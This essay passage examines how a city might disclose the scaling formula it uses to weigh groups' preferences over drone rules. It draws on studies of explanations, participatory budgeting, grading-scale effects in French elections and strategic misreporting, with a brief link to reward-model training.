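The simplest way for the city to disclose its scale is to print the formula in words. For range normalization, one sentence is enough to explain that every group's worst rule gets the same lowest score and every group's best rule gets the same highest score. A patient can then object that her worst rule could kill her, while a shop owner's worst rule would only cost him some sales. This is the main philosophical objection to range normalization, and she can make it without any mathematics.

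Variance normalization is much harder to state in a way that people without technical training can contest. Most people would find nothing to disagree with in "We divide each group's scores by their standard deviation." Under either scale, they also can't tell from the formula who wins, or that rule D, which nobody prefers to A, can affect the result.

Explaining a rule in words may achieve less than expected. *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Explanations?* (Waterschoot, Tintarev and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial with 271 people. Each participant saw five invented diners' ratings of ten restaurants and the restaurant a computer recommended to the group. Four of the diners had similar tastes and the fifth didn't. Depending on the participant, the computer added up the ratings, used least misery, or counted the ratings above 3.

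A third of the conditions gave no explanation, a third gave one sentence, and a third gave the sentence and a bar chart. When the rule was addition, the sentence said that the recommended restaurant had the highest total rating. Participants then predicted recommendations for new groups, picked changes that would alter a recommendation, and looked for mistakes. Neither the sentence nor the chart improved their answers or their sense of understanding, but the rule used affected both of these outcomes.

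This suggests that a city should worry more about whether its rule is easy to follow than about how well it words the notice. But the trial tested a limited kind of disclosure. Each participant saw only one rule, so the explanations never showed that another rule would have led to a different restaurant. The explanatory sentence also adds little for someone who can already see all the ratings and the result. The trial is therefore evidence against relying on a short notice about the formula, but not against the other ways of disclosing a scale.

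### Printing weights and winners

The city could instead print how much each group counts under each scale, and which rule wins. For the four drone rules, the implied weights as shares of the total are:

| Scale | Residents | Shop owners | Patients | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range | 33% | 33% | 33% | A |
| Variance | 30% | 36% | 34% | B |
| Mean-min | 21% | 37% | 42% | C |

Expressing an obscure scaling formula as weights lets people without technical training object to it in familiar terms. Under mean-min scaling, a resident can ask why a patient counts twice as much as she does. The city then has to give a reason, as the White House budget office did for its income weights.

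But the weights depend on how one measures them. The table uses the gap between each group's best and worst rules. If the city used the average gap between two rules drawn at random, the weights under range scaling would be 40 per cent for residents and 30 per cent for each of the other groups. Both sets of figures are correct, so an official who favoured A could print the first set and call the scale perfectly equal, and patients might conclude that they had lost fairly.

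The column of winners needs the least explanation. A patient who sees that C wins under one scale and loses under the others knows that the scale decided her case, even if she doesn't know what variance is. She can demand to know why that scale was chosen, even though she may not be able to name a better one.

The list of winners doesn't show which options were compared. If the official deletes D before making the table, the last column will be A, A, A, and the patient would think that the scale made no difference and that there was nothing to contest. Someone also has to decide which scales to include, and choosing three that all favour A would be just as misleading.

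Some evidence suggests that people can compare rules by their results. In *Designing Digital Voting Systems for Citizens*, Yang, Hausladen and colleagues (2023) studied participatory budgeting, in which residents vote on how a city spends part of its money. Most cities fund the projects with the most votes until the money runs out. The *Method of Equal Shares* gives each voter an equal share of the budget and funds a project only if its supporters can pay for it from their shares. This protects smaller groups because a majority can't spend the whole budget.

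The researchers showed 180 students in Zurich the results of both methods for the same 24 invented projects and asked how fair each result was. One group then read how the methods worked. Another saw graphs of how voters fared, such as how many had at least one of their chosen projects funded. A third saw how the money was divided among districts and types of project. After the explanations, the students judged Equal Shares to be fairer.

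The participants were university students with nothing at stake, so the result may not apply to residents who could lose a playground. Still, they formed a view about two aggregation rules from what the rules did, without needing to study voting theory. Towns also face this choice in practice. Aarau in Switzerland and Wieliczka and Świecie in Poland used Equal Shares in real budget votes in 2023.

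People can prefer one rule when they read its description and another when they see its results. In the experiments in *What Should We Optimize in Participatory Budgeting?* (2021), non-experts chose suitable ways to spend a budget and ranked verbal descriptions of the rules, and the two sets of answers didn't always match. The mismatch was more visible for a rule named after Nash than for simple addition, though the researchers note that their wording may have influenced this. A city that asked residents to vote on descriptions alone might therefore adopt a rule whose results they dislike, which is a good reason to print the results next to the descriptions.

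The research organization Rethink Priorities has already built an interactive version of the list for moral uncertainty. In its Moral Parliament tool, a user gives seats to different moral views, chooses a method for reaching a decision, and sees how the parliament would divide a budget among projects. By changing only the method, the user can see whether the method affects the result. A similar tool for the drone rules could let users remove D and see the effect, which a printed list can hide.

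### Asking about cases

The city could also skip the formulas and ask people which trade-offs they accept. Suppose one flight plan wakes 300 households and gets urgent medicine to a patient in 10 minutes, while another wakes nobody and takes 60 minutes. If someone chooses the faster plan, the city asks again with 400 households, then 500, until the answer changes. A person who switches at 500 would wake 400 households, but not 500, to get the medicine there 50 minutes sooner, which gives the city an approximate rate for weighing sleep against delivery time.

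This lets people object to the trade-off itself, which is what they care about most, but it hides almost everything else. The pair leaves out shop owners. Someone also has to estimate how many households and patients each rule affects before the answers can determine whether A, B or C should win. When people switch at different numbers, someone still has to combine their answers.

*Experimental Assessment of Aggregation Principles in Argumentation-enabled Collective Intelligence* (2016) used examples of a committee's votes and possible verdicts instead of describing the rules behind them, on the grounds that general principles are difficult to explain to non-logicians. A few examples can show which principle people favour in those cases, but not which of two rules they would prefer overall. A resident who answers ten questions about sleep and medicine therefore hasn't endorsed range normalization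 or any other formula.

The heart transplant study, a detailed recent attempt to use paired cases, shows participants two possible outcomes of the whole allocation system side by side. In one pair, option B gains 10.4 years of life per donated heart, against 9.7 under option A, and 67 per cent of those still waiting survive the year, against 54 per cent. But only 57 per cent of patients from disadvantaged communities get a transplant under option B, against 63 per cent under option A. Participants choose A, B or "too close to call", and the computer uses each answer to select the next pair.

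Twenty-six members of academic communities finished the study, making about 40 comparisons each. Others gave up after about eight, and the researchers excluded them. The researchers then tested the fitted weights on ten more pairs per person. The weights predicted 76 per cent of the answers, or 80 per cent without the pairs that people had called too close. This accuracy is decent but far from perfect, and most residents would not have the patience to make that many comparisons for a drone controller.

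The study combines participants' preferences by averaging their rescaled weights, which hides a good deal of disagreement. Patients who are hard to match for biological reasons got an average weight of 0.10, with a standard deviation of 0.16. Since no weight can be below zero, a spread that wide means that a few participants cared about these patients far more than the rest did. In a simulation, a policy optimized by computer for the average weights achieved 95 per cent of the best possible score, compared with 66 per cent for the current American system. But the score is also based on the average weights, so a participant who put most weight on hard-to-match patients could reasonably ask how the new policy scores under her own weights.

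Problems can start before preferences are averaged. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed people about who should receive a kidney and found that models of their individual preferences were often inaccurate. They point out that an aggregate can't represent a population if the models behind it misrepresent its members. They suggest borrowing from citizens' assemblies, in which a selected group discusses a question and tries to agree on a policy. In an assembly, a patient could say that the choice between two flight plans leaves out what matters to her, which she couldn't do on a screen with three buttons.

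An older project, WeBuildAI, let people influence more of the process. Min Kyung Lee and colleagues (2019) worked with a food charity whose algorithm decided which organization should receive each donation. Donors, volunteers, recipients and staff built models of their own preferences, partly by comparing pairs of cases. A Borda count then combined the models' rankings. The researchers also asked participants how much weight each group's rankings should have, but the Borda count itself fixed how many points each rank was worth.

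### The form changes the answers

When a city asks people to grade options instead of comparing them, the grades it offers are also a scale. French voters treated grades of −1, 0 and 1 differently from grades of 0, 1 and 2, even though the two scales differ only in where the zero is and should produce the same winner.

Baujard, Gavrel and colleagues (2017), in *How voters use grade scales in evaluative voting*, ran experimental ballots alongside the real ones during France's 2012 presidential election. Of the 4,319 voters invited, 2,340 took part. Voters in one town graded the ten candidates from 0 to 2, and voters in another graded them from −1 to 1. François Hollande came first on both scales. Marine Le Pen, whom many voters strongly supported and many others rejected, came fifth on the scale from 0 to 2 and eighth on the scale from −1 to 1, behind three minor candidates.

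This comparison has two weaknesses. Voters in different towns used different scales, although the researchers reweighted the ballots to match the national vote. Also, a blank counted as 0, which is the lowest grade on one scale and the middle grade on the other, so candidates voters had never heard of did better on the second scale.

A later experiment, reported in *Some regrettable grading scale effects under different versions of evaluative voting* (Baujard, Igersheim and Lebon, 2020), removed both problems. Voters at the same polling stations in the 2017 election received different ballots at random, and a blank always counted as the lowest grade. In Strasbourg, 1,016 people took part. With three grades, Jacques Cheminade, a little-known candidate, averaged 0.14 on the scale from 0 to 2 and 0.37 on the scale from −1 to 1, after the researchers added 1 to make the figures comparable. Le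 Pen's average hardly changed. Voters seem reluctant to give a negative grade to someone they don't know, but quite willing to give one to someone they reject.

The leading candidate also changed. Jean-Luc Mélenchon led Benoît Hamon by 1.22 to 1.09 on the scale from 0 to 2, but Hamon led by 1.28 to 1.21 on the scale from −1 to 1. Hamon's lead is small enough to be chance, given only about 250 ballots of each kind, and Mélenchon led on both scales when there were four grades. The labels clearly changed some candidates' scores, but they may not have changed the winner.

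A longer scale also made voters' influence less equal. In Hérouville-Saint-Clair, where 661 people took part, 84 per cent of those grading from 0 to 3 used the whole scale, but only 65 per cent of those grading from 0 to 5 did. On the longer scale, a voter whose grades run from 0 to 3 can put at most 3 points between two candidates, while a voter who uses the whole scale can put 5.

Range normalization would fix this by stretching everyone's grades to cover the same range, but it might also override what some voters meant. The researchers think many of them held back the top grade because no candidate deserved it. Sylvain Spinelli, president of a French association that promotes this kind of voting, describes such people as "abstaining just a bit". One sentence on the ballot would be enough to tell voters that the city will stretch their grades. A voter who wants to abstain a little would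 want to know this, while one who misunderstood the scale might be glad of the adjustment.

Some evidence suggests that people would understand a scaling choice. In 2017, the ballots explained how blanks counted, and volunteers reminded voters. Many voters then never ticked the lowest grade, since leaving the line blank had the same effect. They understood a scoring rule when someone told them about it just as they had to use it. In the restaurant trial, by contrast, the diners were imaginary and participants had no vote of their own.

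### Too many settings to show

One objection to disclosure is that nobody could read it all. The drone result depends on the formula, the menu, the size of each group and the way the city asked for scores. If the city printed every combination, readers would struggle to find the few that matter. The problem is worse in AI training, where the weights can change from one prompt to the next.

The city can calculate many combinations and print only those that change the winner. The models in Du's audit did something similar for users who kept the choice. They included the question when people's interests conflicted and mostly left it out when both had the same favourite. A reward model's developer could report how often a different scale changes the highest-scoring response, and which groups of annotators preferred the losing response.

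Such a summary depends on which combinations the city tried. To guard against a selection that suits the city, it could let anyone request a new calculation with a different scale or without a particular option. A shop owner who asked for the result without D would learn that B would lose under all three scales. She could then ask who put D on the list, even if she didn't understand why B loses without it.

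### Disclosure that invites gaming

Publishing the scale also helps people learn how to exploit it. Under variance scaling, residents can make A win by pretending to find D as bad as B and C, but they are unlikely to think of this if they have never heard of the formula.

Keeping the scale secret protects the city only from people without resources or connections. Shop owners with a trade association could hire someone to work out the formula, and the official who draws up the menu already knows it. If an official adds a slightly worse copy of A to help C under mean-min scaling, residents will notice only if they know that copies can change the result. So publishing the scale makes it easier for groups to misreport their preferences, but harder for officials to rig the menu unnoticed. Rigging the menu seems worse to me, because one official can do it alone, while a group has to coordinate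 its members.

The city can reduce the first danger by publishing the formula before it collects scores and withholding each group's scores until everyone has reported. Under variance scaling, a group that knows nothing about the others' scores does best by reporting its own honestly. Withholding scores would stop subtler tricks that depend on knowing how close two rules are, but it wouldn't stop the residents here, since anyone can see that D, with its extra fee, won't beat A.

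### Disclosure without power

The most serious objection is that people may learn exactly how a scale works and still be unable to change it. A notice can then do harm if the city treats patients' silence as consent and later claims they accepted the rule.

Under the veto rules that Dong and colleagues propose for collective consent, people can always identify a group of voters responsible for an exclusion. They call this "a minimal form of accountability". It is minimal because patients who learned that shop owners had blocked C would have no right to a reply, and the shop owners would have no reason to give way.

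The city could let the groups choose the scale. If the groups already know the drone rules, each will vote for the formula that favours it. Residents will vote for range, shop owners for variance and patients for mean-min, and the vote will be a three-way tie. Counting how strongly each group cares about the formula would require a scale, which is what they are trying to choose.

People would have a better chance of agreeing on a formula before anyone had listed the rules to choose from. A shop owner who doesn't yet know which rules the city will consider can't tell which formula will help him most, so he has some reason to look for one he could accept even if he lost. This works less well for patients. They already know that they will need one thing from the controller and care little about the rest, and anyone who explains the three formulas to them properly will also have told them that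 mean-min suits people with such preferences.
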